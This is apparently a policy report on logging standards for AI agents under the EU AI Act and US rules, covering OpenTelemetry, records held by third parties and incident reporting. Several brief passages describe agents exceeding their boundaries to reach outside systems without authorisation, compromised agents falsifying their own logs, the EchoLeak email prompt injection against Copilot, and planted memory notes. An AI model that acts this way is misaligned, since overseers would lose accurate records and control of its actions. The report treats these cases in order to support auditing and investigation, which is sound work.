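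The largest public evidence on missing data comes from the Chinese technology company Alibaba. *Systemizing and Mitigating Topological Inconsistencies in Alibaba’s Microservice Call-graph Datasets* (Huye, Liu and Sambasivan, 2024) found that 35% of the company's 2021 traces and 11% of its 2022 traces had lost all record of at least one call. Over 99% of the 2021 traces and about 86% of the 2022 traces had at least one inconsistency of some kind, but these figures overstate the problem because the most common inconsistency was a missing duplicate entry, which doesn't change the shape of the trace.

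Even those shares are minimums, because Huye and colleagues could detect a missing call only when it left a gap between two surviving ones, not at the start or end of a trace. In the refund example, the payment is the last operation, so if span 5 were lost, the retailer's trace would end with the model choosing an action.

Alibaba's and the video platform's systems are much larger than most firms', and neither study covered agents, so the rates may not apply to most firms' agents. But the causes are ordinary, and agents that call many outside tools seem at least as exposed to them.

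A compromised agent may also falsify or suppress its own log. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian et al., 2026), which drew on 23 experts, warns that the EU AI Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may run out before anyone recognises a compromise that developed gradually.

### Records the firm doesn't write

Supporters of using firms' records can reply that independent ones already exist. An agent that affects the outside world usually has to go through someone else's system, and that system often keeps a log of its own:

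| Who writes the record | What it could show about the refund | What it would leave open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Payment company | The amount, the destination account and the time | Why the agent chose that account |
| Model company | The text it received and the reply it sent | Whether the retailer's software followed the reply |
| Outside authorisation service | Who gave the agent permission to pay, and up to what amount | Whether the agent used the permission |
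| Buyer's mail provider | That the buyer received a confirmation | Whether the refund reached the right account |

If the payment company records the trace identifier in W3C's header, an auditor can match the payment company's records to the retailer's. A payment missing from the retailer's log suggests an omission. An entry in the retailer's log with no matching payment may be false, or the request may have failed.

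Experiments by Dai and colleagues suggest that this kind of comparison works well. They kept a separate log of what passed between the agent's software and the model and of which programs ran, then compared it with the agent's records from 84 runs using rules fixed in advance. The comparison detected 64 of 66 altered records and raised no false alarms about added or changed content in the 84 unaltered ones. People who had only the agent's record did much worse in an earlier set of runs, where majority votes among three readers flagged 37% of altered records and 10% of unaltered ones.

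The model company's stored copies of all 708 model calls in the 84 runs also matched the separate log exactly. This is encouraging for regulators because the firm running the agent can't edit those copies. However, the runs were coding tasks of at most seven minutes in a controlled environment, and a business with several tools and suppliers would be harder to cover.

Outside records are also weakest for many of the decisions the EU AI Act treats as high-risk. A payment company sees a refund because it leaves the retailer's systems, but an agent that ranks job applicants may only change a number in the employer's own database. The model company might have a copy of the text behind the ranking, but if the employer runs the model on its own computers, there may be no outside record at all. The employer would then have to build a separate recorder, as Dai and colleagues did, and let someone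 else control it.

A record that is independent of the retailer can still be biased. If a bug in the payment company's software changed the account number, the payment company would have its own reasons to keep a misleading record. An investigator would still want to check its log against the model company's or the retailer's copy of the request.

### Who would keep and release them

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that every service an agent calls should sign a receipt for the call, encrypt it and post it to a public log that exposes later changes. The retailer couldn't forge a receipt for the refund, because only the payment company has the signing key. The overhead isn't much of an obstacle, since a receipt in Figuera's tests took up less than half a kilobyte and about half a millisecond of computing time.

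Receipts don't fully ensure that the record is complete. The public log could return ten valid receipts when twenty exist, and each of the ten would pass every check. Services that don't take part produce no receipts. The receipts are also encrypted for the agent's owner, here the retailer, so a regulator would need the retailer's cooperation to read them. Figuera suggests encrypting each receipt for a regulator as well, but hasn't built this.

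The bigger obstacle is that services have little reason to issue receipts. Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at "zero" and suggests this could change if the law required receipts, if payment systems settled only transactions that had them, or if customers paid more for services that issued them. For refunds, tying receipts to payment seems the most natural option, since the payment company already has to record the transaction. But that wouldn't cover agents that read medical files or reject job applicants. A legal requirement could, but it would have to apply to many companies that don't think of themselves as part of an AI system.

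The EU AI Act's retention duties don't currently apply to tool suppliers such as the payment company. That company probably keeps transaction records for its own purposes, but the Act's logging rules don't require it to store the trace identifier or give its records to someone investigating the retailer's agent. The model company might delete its copies after a month, before the buyer has complained.

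Zhao suggests that guidance should ask firms to name an independent writer for every class of consequential action and to routinely compare that writer's records with their own. This would at least reveal the gaps before an incident. If the retailer can't name anyone outside the firm who records what its agent does, a regulator would know that it could never confirm a claim that the agent always followed the rules. But naming the payment company doesn't oblige it to do anything, so the retailer would also need a contract that specifies which fields the payment company keeps, for how long, and who may see them.

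## Whether law can rest on an open technical specification

Some document has to name the fields in whatever records a regulator relies on. A statute is a poor place for them, since amending it can take years, while OpenTelemetry renamed the field for a model's provider in an ordinary release. Legislators therefore tend to write the goal into law and leave the detail to a technical standard. The EU and the US both have procedures for this, but they work best with documents that change slowly, and OpenTelemetry's agent conventions still change quickly.

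### How a European standard gets legal effect

EU law recognises three European standards bodies: CEN, its electrotechnical counterpart CENELEC, and ETSI, which covers telecommunications. Only they can adopt harmonised standards. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting* describes the usual steps, which for the AI Act's logging standard are:

1. **Request.** The Commission formally asks for a standard. The current request, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025), covers ten areas, including logging. It replaced one from May 2023 that the Commission had based on its proposal for the Act.
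2. **Drafting.** A joint committee of CEN and CENELEC writes the text.
3. **Enquiry and vote.** National standards bodies comment on the draft and later vote on it. The logging draft's enquiry ended in August 2026.
4. **Publication.** CEN and CENELEC publish the standard, and national bodies such as Germany's DIN sell it.
5. **Citation.** The Commission checks that the standard covers the legal requirements it is meant to cover, then cites it in the Official Journal. The Commission hires consultants to help with this check for some laws, but decided to assess the AI Act's standards itself.

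Citation gives a standard legal force. Under the European Union's *Article 40*, authorities presume that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements if it conforms to a cited standard that covers them. Suppose the retailer also used its refund agent to decide which customers may buy on credit, which would probably make the agent high-risk. If the retailer followed a cited logging standard, an authority that found its logs inadequate would have to show why. The retailer could ignore the standard, but it would then have to show that its logs serve the purposes in Article 12. In September 2026 Mahale searched for a cited standard under the Act and found none.

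The Commission gave CEN and CENELEC until 31 August 2025, about ten weeks after it adopted the request. The request expires on 28 February 2027, but CEN plans to publish the logging standard three months after that. The Commission has already replaced one request partly to allow more time, and it will presumably have to extend this one too.

Makers of products covered by other EU safety laws may wait longer for a complete set of standards. The 2026 amendments require the Commission to request standards that help firms comply with the AI Act and those laws together. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) says the aim is to let firms follow one set of standards instead of two. But the European Union expects the combined standards to build on ones the Commission has already cited, so the combined standards must come later.

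If the standards bodies don't produce suitable standards, the Commission can write the technical rules itself. The European Union's *Article 41 Common specifications* (2024) lets it adopt "common specifications", which give firms the same presumption, if two conditions are met. The standardisation request must have failed in one of several ways, such as a missed deadline, and the Commission must not expect to cite a suitable standard within a reasonable period. The first condition seems to hold, since the bodies missed the 2025 deadline. The second is harder to argue while CEN has a draft that has been through its enquiry.

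Common specifications put more pressure on firms than harmonised standards do. A firm that doesn't follow a common specification must justify that its own solution is at least equivalent. If the Commission later cites a harmonised standard on the same subject, it has to repeal the specification.

### Why OpenTelemetry can't enter directly

OpenTelemetry isn't one of the three recognised bodies, so its conventions can't become a harmonised standard, however many firms use them. CEN could refer to them in its own standard, but under the Commission's request such references must be clear and specific, and CEN should avoid chains of references from one standard to the next. A clause that only points to another standard can't claim to cover the legal requirement that the other standard addresses. A clause such as "record tool calls as OpenTelemetry defines them" therefore probably wouldn't give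 firms a presumption of conformity. CEN would have to specify the fields itself, perhaps by copying them from a fixed version of the conventions.

A longer route runs through ISO. Under the Vienna Agreement, a 1991 cooperation framework between ISO and CEN, ISO leads on subjects where international experts are already working, and CEN works alongside it or builds on the result. Leon Smith calls the two logging standards the clearest examples of this in the AI Act programme. ISO/IEC's logging draft also has a European number, prEN ISO/IEC 24970, and the catalogue links it to the Commission's requests. CEN's companion draft maps the technical content onto the Act in an annex.

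The second document exists partly because the Commission doesn't accept international standards automatically. In its request, the Commission says that harmonised standards should not be based on ISO or IEC texts unless those texts are compatible with the Act's purpose and approach, including its definitions. A logging standard written for any AI system in any country would be unlikely to meet that condition on its own.

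OpenTelemetry could first try to get its agent conventions approved as an ISO standard. ISO and IEC's joint technical committee has a procedure for voting on an existing outside specification without redrafting it from scratch. The Joint Development Foundation, part of the Linux Foundation family, can submit specifications this way, and OpenTelemetry is also a Linux Foundation project. But the procedure suits finished texts, and the agent conventions are still labelled Development. If the vote succeeded, CEN would still have to adopt the resulting ISO standard, and the Commission would have to cite it.

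Common specifications would be more direct. The Commission could write a profile of the kind described earlier, copy the field names from one version of the conventions, and publish it free in the Official Journal. It would then have to update the list as the conventions changed, work it normally leaves to standards bodies.

Public procurement offers a less direct route. EU standardisation law lets the Commission identify technical specifications from bodies other than the three recognised European standards organisations, so that public buyers can refer to them. In 2014 it identified IPv6, the internet addressing system from the IETF. If it did the same for OpenTelemetry, a city buying a customer-service agent could ask for OpenTelemetry traces in its tender. This would create demand for a common format among firms that sell to governments, though it wouldn't give the supplier a presumption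 of conformity under the AI Act.

### Does the law define log content in a circle?

Article 12 states what the logs are for but, outside remote biometric identification, doesn't specify what they must contain. Mahale points out that the paragraph on logging in the Commission's request for a standard is only 32 words long. It asks for record-keeping specifications that must "comprehensively cover all elements referred to in Article 12". Mahale calls this delegation circular, because the Act leaves the logs' content to the standard and the request refers back to the Act.

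The two texts support most of this. The request specifies no log content of its own. It uses almost the same wording for eight of its ten areas, so logging didn't receive unusually little attention. But the Commission was more specific about accuracy. It defined the word, told the standards bodies to make providers select, declare and measure suitable metrics, and asked for tools specific to certain kinds of system. It could have asked for similar detail on logging, such as a minimum set of events or a field for the person who authorised an action.

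Calling the references circular still seems too strong. A general part of the request, which applies to all ten areas, asks for technical specifications detailed enough to ensure compliance. Where applicable, the standards must also include objectively verifiable criteria and workable methods for checking them. A standard that merely repeated Article 12 would not meet these requirements. The Commission requires CEN and CENELEC to specify what the logs should contain but leaves the choice to them, which is a fairly normal way to delegate a technical job.

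Mahale acknowledges that the draft standard, CEN's *prEN 18229-1*, might supply the missing content. Anyone can buy the draft, and part of it is free to read, although Mahale treats it as unavailable to the public. It goes beyond the Act, with separate clauses on storage, protection and the events that support each of Article 12's purposes. But, like ISO/IEC 24970, it lets the firm decide much of what to log.

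Much of the decision has therefore passed from the legislature to the Commission, then to CEN, and finally to the firm. Two firms could log very different things and both claim to follow the standard. For a regulator, that may be worse than circular delegation, which would at least leave an obvious gap for someone to fill.

CEN couldn't entirely solve this by writing stricter rules, because following a harmonised standard is voluntary and the legal duty remains the one in Article 12. If the standard required far more than the article does, some firms would skip it and argue that their simpler logs were enough. A legislator or regulator that wants particular fields in every firm's logs would probably have to require them in law.

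### The American route

The US has no general counterpart to the presumption of conformity. The National Technology Transfer and Advancement Act of 1995 requires federal agencies to use voluntary consensus standards rather than write their own, unless doing so would be unlawful or impractical. The White House Office of Management and Budget explains how in Circular A-119. Under the 2016 version, a voluntary consensus body must be open and balanced, offer due process and appeals, and decide by consensus. An agency can cite such a body's standard in a regulation or require it in a contract.

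OpenTelemetry is open and works largely by consensus, but people from monitoring companies hold many of its leading positions, so it might not count as balanced. That is a smaller obstacle than Europe's closed list of standards bodies, because the circular doesn't stop agencies from using other standards when those suit the purpose. A federal agency buying a customer-service agent could require OpenTelemetry traces in the contract without waiting for an ISO standard. The requirement would bind only that supplier, but suppliers that build a feature for a large buyer often offer it to everyone.

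The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has no general power to regulate AI firms, would be the obvious agency to recommend a format. Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation announced AI Agent Standards Initiative* (2026) records that a NIST centre launched the initiative on 17 February 2026. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the initiative supports industry-led standards and open protocols, and will likely cover security, identity, interoperability and testing. Logging isn't listed separately, but around the same time the centre asked the public how to audit agents' activity and keep their actions traceable. Pillsbury notes that NIST's frameworks aren't binding but often influence procurement and what supervisors expect, especially in finance.

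NIST has since published several documents that touch on logging:

- **March 2026.** A report on monitoring deployed AI by NIST (2026) drew on three workshops and a review of research. It describes a lack of trusted standards for monitoring and fragmented logging across distributed systems. One attendee called for "cross-provider standardization".
- **October 2026.** NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026) sets out ten voluntary practices, among them monitoring agents for unexpected activity, securing the monitors, and collecting and retaining evidence. It is mainly for organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents, though it may also apply to those that deploy them.
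- **October 2026.** In *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems*, Booth (2026) continued a NIST blog series on how agents identify themselves and get permission to act.
- **November 2026.** NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026) announced a report on a May workshop with more than 400 participants. It lists monitoring and evidence collection among the areas for future work.

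The March report is the most relevant to telemetry, but it collects problems and doesn't propose a format. Some attendees doubted that a better format would be enough. One asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring "when there are many compliance failures", which is similar to the argument for independent records. Evidence collection is still on NIST's list of future work, so a federal log format for agents doesn't look close.

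### SPDX and software inventories

Two other open specifications already appear in US rules. The first, SPDX, is a format for listing the components in software. If researchers find a flaw in a widely used component, a buyer can search these lists to see which of its programs contain that component. The Linux Foundation has hosted SPDX since 2010.

In May 2021, a few months after it was discovered that attackers had reached several federal agencies through SolarWinds software, an executive order told the Commerce Department to define the minimum contents of a software bill of materials, a list of the components in a piece of software. The department's telecommunications agency, NTIA, did so in July. It named seven data fields, including the supplier, component and version, and accepted three formats: SPDX, CycloneDX and SWID tags. In August ISO and IEC published SPDX 2.2.1 as ISO/IEC 5962.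 It had been submitted through the Joint Development Foundation, which could also submit OpenTelemetry's conventions. In September 2022 OMB told agencies that any software bill of materials they required from a supplier had to be in one of the formats NTIA had named.

SPDX was usable because NTIA separated the content from the format. A supplier had to provide seven facts in any of three formats, including SPDX, so changes to SPDX didn't affect which facts were required. The ISO vote gave cautious buyers a formal standard without a committee having to write a competing one.

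But the ISO edition soon fell behind, still describing version 2.2.1 when the project released SPDX 3.0 in April 2024. The new version had a different data model, and programs written for older versions couldn't read it without changes. Accepting three formats also meant that buyers needed software that could handle all of them, and converting a list from one format to another could lose information.

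OMB withdrew its instruction in January 2026 and left agencies to decide what evidence to ask suppliers for. SPDX is still widely used, but an administration can drop a requirement set by memo much more easily than one set by regulation.

### FHIR and health records

FHIR is a closer model for agent telemetry because it became part of binding certification rules. FHIR defines how computer systems exchange health data such as prescriptions and test results. HL7, a health-data standards organisation, develops it and lets anyone read and copy it for free.

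The US health department's technology office (ONC) sets the certification rules for electronic health record software. Certification is formally voluntary, but hospitals and many doctors can lose Medicare money if they don't use certified products. ONC's 2015 rules required certified software to let other applications retrieve a patient's data but didn't specify a format. Developers built different interfaces, so an application that worked with one hospital's records might not work with another's.

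ONC fixed this with a May 2020 rule that required FHIR Release 4, the first version in which HL7 promised to keep core parts stable. FHIR leaves many fields optional, so the rule also required a profile called US Core, which narrows the options for American use. ONC itself decides which kinds of data the software must be able to share. It also supplies a free program that tests whether a product complies.

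The most useful part for agents is ONC's Standards Version Advancement Process. ONC asks for public comments on updated standards and approves some of them, usually once a year. Developers can then move to an approved version without waiting for a new regulation, provided they notify their customers, or stay on the version in the regulation.

FHIR is now the normal way to get data out of certified American record systems, but the rule had difficulties. ONC postponed the main deadline from May to December 2022 because of the pandemic. Because ONC approves several versions at once, an application may have to work with all of them. More importantly, the process has handled small updates better than large ones. HL7 published Release 5 in March 2023, yet ONC kept Release 4 when it revised its rules in January 2024.

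For agents, several pieces of this arrangement are missing:

| Part of the FHIR arrangement | What it does | Nearest equivalent for agents in December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FHIR Release 4 | Gives the law a stable version to name | None; the agent conventions have no stable release |
| ONC's list of data | Lets the regulator decide which facts matter | None for most agents |
| US Core | Makes optional fields mandatory | A regulatory profile, which nobody has adopted |
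| Free test program | Checks a product before certification | OpenTelemetry's tools can check records against published conventions |
| Yearly approval of versions | Updates the standard without a new rule | None |
| Medicare payments | Give users a reason to buy certified products | None for most agents |

Developers of health record software adopted FHIR because their customers would have lost money otherwise. The EU AI Act's fines could provide a similar incentive for high-risk systems, but a customer-service agent would usually not fall into that category.

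### Frozen versions

When a US regulation incorporates a standard, it covers only the edition it names. The Commission insists on specific references, which has a similar effect. This limit is justified because, without it, a private group could change people's legal duties by merging an edit on GitHub.

In the refund example, a rule written in summer 2025 that named version 1.36 of the conventions would have required the retailer to record the provider under `gen_ai.system`. A year later, an up-to-date recording library would have used `gen_ai.provider.name`, and the retailer would have broken the rule by upgrading. One author whom NIST quotes on monitoring expects standards written today to be insufficient within a year.

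ONC's procedure answers most of this objection. A regulator could approve both versions and publish a table of renamed fields. OpenTelemetry data can also be labeled with the version of the conventions it follows, so an investigator could tell which names to search for. But a table can't recover a fact that is no longer recorded under a newer version, such as the responding model on an agent span. A regulator would have to keep requiring that fact separately, as NTIA did with its seven fields.

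### Paid standards

The German and English edition of the draft ISO logging standard starts at €105.20 (DIN, 2025). That is trivial for a retailer that already pays for engineers and storage. It matters more to volunteers who write free recording libraries, and to customers or researchers who want to know what a firm's logs should contain. The full set of standards may cost several times more, because CEN's logging draft includes content from three other standards in its requirements.

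Standards bodies can reply that sales help pay for their work, and that €105 is cheap compared with hiring a lawyer to interpret Article 12. Access has also improved since March 2024, when the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. The Commission acknowledges in its request that people may ask to see the standards it commissions. A standard that can be read on request is still less useful to a programmer than OpenTelemetry's files, which anyone can download, copy and build into a tool.

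### Vendor influence

A regulator that relied on OpenTelemetry would depend on a group in which monitoring vendors are prominent. Moving the work to a formal standards body might not solve this. The campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory complained about how the European Commission oversees the AI Act's standards, and the European Ombudsman opened an inquiry into whether the process is transparent and inclusive (*How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

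Formal standards bodies have duties that OpenTelemetry lacks. CEN and CENELEC must report to the European Commission every three months, and their reports must cover how they have involved small firms and civil society. The Commission also wants public authorities to take part at every stage. OpenTelemetry's defenders can answer that anyone may read its discussions and propose a change, while standards committees do much of their work in private.

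Neither answer gives the buyer of the coffee machine much say over whether the refund record has a field for the destination account. Dividing the work as the FHIR rules do seems more promising than trying to perfect either group's membership. The regulator would require, after public consultation, that a refund record identify the account, and engineers would name the field and choose its encoding.

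### The risk of slowing the standard down

Once a law depends on a field in a specification, the specification's maintainers have to be more cautious about changing it. That could harm agent conventions, which are still being developed as people learn what agents do. A mandate in 2024 would have preceded most of the current fields for agents and tools, and regulators might have pressed OpenTelemetry to preserve a design that recorded only model calls. FHIR has a milder version of the problem, since American developers have less reason to support Release 5 while the rules name Release 4.

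Supporters can reply that regulators, investigators and the large companies that won't install beta software all need a specification that doesn't change too quickly. A mandate may also speed up adoption, as it did with FHIR. The law would do less damage if it named only a few fields and left the rest free to change. It would be fairly safe to require W3C's Trace Context, a finished standard since 2020, but not the structure of an agent's chat history, which OpenTelemetry rewrote in 2025.

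Timing may matter more than the choice of route. If OpenTelemetry publishes a stable set of agent conventions well before December 2027, a regulator could name that version and copy ONC's procedure for later versions. Until then, NTIA's approach looks safer. The regulator would list the facts a firm must be able to produce, accept any documented format that includes them, and publish a mapping to OpenTelemetry's current names as guidance, which it can change without amending the law.

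## Whether traces can support incident reporting

Incident-reporting laws already list some of the facts that a firm must be able to produce, so they are a good test of what a trace can supply. The main one for agents in the EU is Article 73 of the AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to the authorities. Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an event that leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025) includes early detection of risks and quick action among the duty's aims.

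Under Article 73, the provider must report as soon as it establishes that its system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. It can send an incomplete report first and complete it later. It must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect a later search for causes. The article doesn't mention logs, so it doesn't explicitly stop a provider from deleting old traces on its usual schedule.

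Several other duties could also apply to agents or to the models inside them:

| Rule | Who reports | To whom | Deadline after becoming aware |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | National market surveillance authority | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or an infringement that harms people in several countries |
| AI Act, Article 75(1a) | Providers of high-risk systems that the AI Office supervises | AI Office | As under Article 73 |
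| AI Act, Article 55, and the EU code of practice | Providers of the most capable general-purpose models | AI Office | 2 to 15 days under the code, depending on the harm |
| California's frontier-model law | Developers of frontier models | State Office of Emergency Services | 15 days; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | State authorities | 72 hours |

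The 2026 amendments to the AI Act extended the AI Office's supervisory powers under Article 75 and made the office, which is part of the European Commission, the recipient of some incident reports. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the amendments, the office supervises most systems whose provider also developed the underlying model, and systems built into very large online platforms. A model company that sold a recruitment agent built on its own model would report to the AI Office, while an employer that built the same agent on another company's model would report to its national authority. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that financial firms already report technical incidents under another EU law, so they would use the AI Act's channel only for breaches of fundamental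 rights, such as discriminatory loan decisions.

None of these rules covers the retailer's refund agent. It isn't high-risk, and the retailer doesn't develop models.

### Whether Article 73 already applies

Pustozerova and colleagues state that Article 73 has applied since 2 August 2026, although the amendments postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems. The dates support this, because the postponement covers Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which contain the logging duties, and Article 73 is in Chapter IX. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) notes that the Act's remaining provisions began to apply on 2 August unless the amendments postponed them.

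But Article 73 probably doesn't bind anyone yet. It applies only to high-risk systems, and most of Article 6, which defines them, is also postponed. Article 111(2) supports the same reading. It exempts systems put on the market before the new dates from "this Regulation", not just from the logging rules, until their design changes significantly. That includes every system on the market today. A court could still disagree, because legislators could easily have listed Article 73 among the postponed provisions if they had wanted to postpone it.

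If Pustozerova and colleagues are right, the provider of a recruitment agent must already explain incidents that it has no duty to log. The provider might also not hear about them, because the rule requiring deployers to tell providers about serious incidents is in one of the postponed sections. If they are wrong, the EU will get no mandatory reports about high-risk agents until December 2027, and it may never get them for agents launched before then and not significantly changed. Either way, a firm investigating an incident in 2026 has to use whatever telemetry it chose to keep.

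### Looking for causes

A report that only listed an agent's actions wouldn't help anyone prevent the next incident. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapt methods that accident investigators use to find causes. In aviation, for example, investigators sort causes into four levels, from a pilot's slip up to the way the airline runs its operations. For agents, Ezell and colleagues propose three categories:

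- **System factors** come from how developers built the agent. They include training data, training methods, the standing instructions and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to users and tools.
- **Contextual factors** come from the particular situation, such as an unclear request, a faulty tool or misleading information.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible flaws in how the agent noticed information, interpreted it, chose an action or carried the action out. Ezell and colleagues don't assume that agents think as people do.

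The five possible explanations of the refund to account 7730 fit these categories fairly well:

| Possible explanation | Category |
| --- | --- |
| The retailer's instructions said to refund whoever received the goods | System factor |
| A bug between the model and the payment tool changed the account | System factor |
| The order lookup returned only the recipient's account | Contextual factor |
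| The lookup returned both accounts without labels, and the model guessed | Contextual factor that led to a cognitive error |
| The lookup labelled both accounts correctly, and the model chose the wrong one | Cognitive error |

The categories are useful mainly because they suggest different repairs. The retailer can rewrite its instructions or fix the bug, and whoever maintains the order system can label the accounts. If the model misread clear labels, the retailer might need a check outside the model that compares the destination with the account that paid.

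### The records an investigator needs

Ezell and colleagues list 18 kinds of record and mark which categories of cause each can help identify. The table combines some of these records into single rows and compares them with *Gen AI*, OpenTelemetry's list of attributes, as it stood when the project moved the attributes to a new repository.

| Record | Causes it helps identify | Nearest OpenTelemetry field | Position in the conventions |
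| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Standing instructions | System | `gen_ai.system_instructions` | Opt-in |
| User's prompts | Contextual | `gen_ai.input.messages` | Opt-in |
| Outside information the agent read | Contextual | `gen_ai.tool.call.result` | Opt-in |
| Logs from scaffolding, such as filters | System | None | Developers can add their own spans |
| Model's reasoning text | All three | Count of reasoning tokens | No separate field for the text |
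| Model's responses and actions | All three | Output messages, tool arguments, tool name | Text opt-in; tool name recommended |
| Times and identifiers | All three | Span times, trace and conversation IDs | Mostly present by default |
| System documents, change logs and code | System | Agent version | Documents and code absent |
| Settings for the model call | All three | Temperature, random seed, model version | Recommended or conditionally required |
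| Access to the model or system itself | All three | None | Outside telemetry |
| Tool's identity and version | Contextual | `gen_ai.tool.name` | No field for the version |
| What the tool does and how to use it | Contextual | `gen_ai.tool.definitions` | Opt-in |
| Access requirements, and data the tool holds on the user | Contextual | None | Absent |
| State of the tool before and after | Contextual | None | Absent |
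| Tool errors | Contextual | `error.type` | Conditionally required when an operation fails |

A strength of the conventions is that they include settings such as temperature, which controls the randomness in a model's output, and a seed, which makes a repeated request more likely to return the same result. An investigator who had both, along with the exact model and the full input, could rerun the refund request many times and see how often the model picked 7730. The settings are of little use without the input, which is recorded only on an opt-in basis.

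Only five of the 18 records help to identify cognitive errors. Two of these, the settings and access to the model, are mainly for re-running the incident. The other three are the reasoning text, the model's responses and actions, and the times and identifiers. Of these three, a default trace has the times and identifiers and perhaps the tool's name. It could show that the agent called `issue_refund` after looking up the order, but not whether the agent misread anything.

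Some of the missing records matter less, because a firm can keep its change logs in a document store and look them up by the agent's version. The state of a tool at the time of the incident is harder to recover. Suppose a clerk at the retailer corrects the order record the day after the buyer complains. An investigator who opens it a month later will see clearly labelled accounts and might wrongly conclude that the model had seen them too.

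Ezell and colleagues studied EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that let a malicious email extract private data. From public information, they couldn't tell whether Copilot had failed to recognise the email's hidden instructions as malicious, or had recognised them and complied anyway. These failures might need different fixes. To tell them apart, an investigator would need Copilot's activity logs and reasoning text, which Microsoft hasn't published.

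Ezell and colleagues propose that firms include the exact versions, the non-sensitive settings, a description of the tools and a redacted log in an incident report, and keep the complete logs in case investigators ask for them. This division seems sensible. Ezell and colleagues have illustrated their framework with examples, but they haven't tested whether two investigators with the same records would reach the same conclusion.

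### What 23 experts would add

Pustozerova and colleagues focus on security incidents, in which someone attacks or takes over an agent. Two editors developed a list of 17 elements by comparing agents with other AI systems and drawing on input from 23 experts in universities and industry. The experts contributed in their own fields and didn't necessarily endorse every part of the paper. They didn't vote on the list or test it on real incidents, so it is best read as an informed checklist. The elements that go furthest beyond Ezell and colleagues concern four things.

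Some agents have a memory, where they keep notes between conversations. If the refund agent found a note saying that refunds for gifts go to the recipient, an investigator would want to know who wrote it and when. Pustozerova and colleagues therefore want a record of everything the agent read from memory and every change it made. OpenTelemetry's older list of fields has none for this, but Wang reports that the new repository had defined memory operations by August 2026.

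An agent may delegate a person's request to another agent. The incident report should cover the whole chain of delegation and the identity used for each tool call, because an agent that acts with a customer's permissions can do different damage from one that acts with the retailer's. OpenTelemetry's list has no field for the chain. Pustozerova and colleagues also list authentication tokens, which show what an agent had permission to use. A firm would have to record a hash or an identifier instead of the token itself, because anyone who read a working token in a report might be able to use it.

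Pustozerova and colleagues want a record of both the autonomy that the design allowed and the autonomy that the agent actually had at the time. For example, the retailer may have designed the agent so that a manager approves every refund above €100. If somebody switched that step off during a busy week, the design documents would still describe human approval. A trace might contain an approval step, but the conventions have no field for what the design required.

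They cite incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic as evidence that firms need to describe their agents more systematically. The OpenAI case involved the model-hosting site Hugging Face, and the Anthropic case involved cybersecurity evaluations. In both cases, agents exceeded their intended boundaries and gained unauthorised access to outside systems. To report such an incident, a firm needs a record of the agent's intended boundaries as well as its actions.

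An incident can result from miscommunication between agents even when neither malfunctions on its own. One agent might correctly report that a parcel went to the recipient, and another might take "the recipient" to mean the person owed the refund. An investigator would need the messages between them, but OpenTelemetry's conventions make recording those messages optional.

Pustozerova and colleagues do not specify which elements should be mandatory or how much activity a firm should log from before and after an incident. Those decisions would determine much of the cost. A record of every memory read and every message between agents could be far larger than the traces that developers already struggle to store.

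### Slow attacks and compromises without harm

Memory is also the main reason the Act's six-month minimum for keeping logs may be too short. Suppose an attacker gets a false note into the refund agent's memory in January, and the agent first acts on it in September. If the retailer deletes its logs after six months, the September trace may show that the agent read the note, but the January record of who wrote it will be gone. Repeated small changes would be even harder to trace, because the investigator would need to see all of them to notice the pattern.

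Model companies may keep their copies for even less time. Ezell and colleagues found that in 2025 Anthropic stored inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, and for up to two years when it detected a policy violation. Some customers had agreements under which it normally stored nothing. The EU code of practice requires model companies that sign it to keep their incident documentation for at least five years, but that doesn't help if a firm deleted the log before anyone noticed the incident.

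Firms could keep small, important records for longer, such as changes to memory, permissions and instructions, and let the rest expire. Ezell and colleagues suggest something similar for risky uses, where firms would keep records for a default period and extend it when they open an investigation.

Longer retention wouldn't help with incidents that a firm never has to report. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that the duty to report under Article 73 depends on whether harm occurred, not on whether someone compromised the agent. If an attacker planted the note and the retailer found it before any money moved, the retailer would have nothing to report, even if the same attack would work on a thousand other agents. OlarteMoure's *How to report serious AI incidents* describes the Commission's draft guidance as covering systems that cause "or may cause" the listed harms, which might include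 near misses. But guidance can't change the Act, whose definition covers only events that directly or indirectly lead to harm.

Other rules fill some of the gap. Data protection law requires firms to report many leaks of personal data, and the code of practice covers serious cybersecurity breaches involving a model. Neither fits well when a retailer finds a false note in its agent's memory and deletes it.

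### A report on the refund

Suppose an authority asked the retailer for a report on the refund anyway. The Commission's draft template has five sections, starting with administrative information and data on the system, according to OlarteMoure. A simplified version might look like this:

| Entry | Draft answer | Where it comes from |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reporting firm and contact | The retailer's compliance manager | Person |
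| System and version | `refund-assistant` 2.4.0 | Trace |
| Model | `support-large-0914` | Trace, if the responding model was recorded |
| Time of the event | From 0.0 to 6.4 seconds after the message arrived | Trace |
| When the firm became aware | When the buyer complained about the missing refund | Person |
| Sequence of steps | Read message, look up order, choose action, pay refund | Trace |
| What went wrong | €180 went to 7730 instead of 2214 | Amount and account from the trace with content capture; that it was wrong, from a person |
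| Who was affected | The buyer, who hasn't received the €180 | Person |
| Kind of harm | None of those in Article 3(49) | Person |
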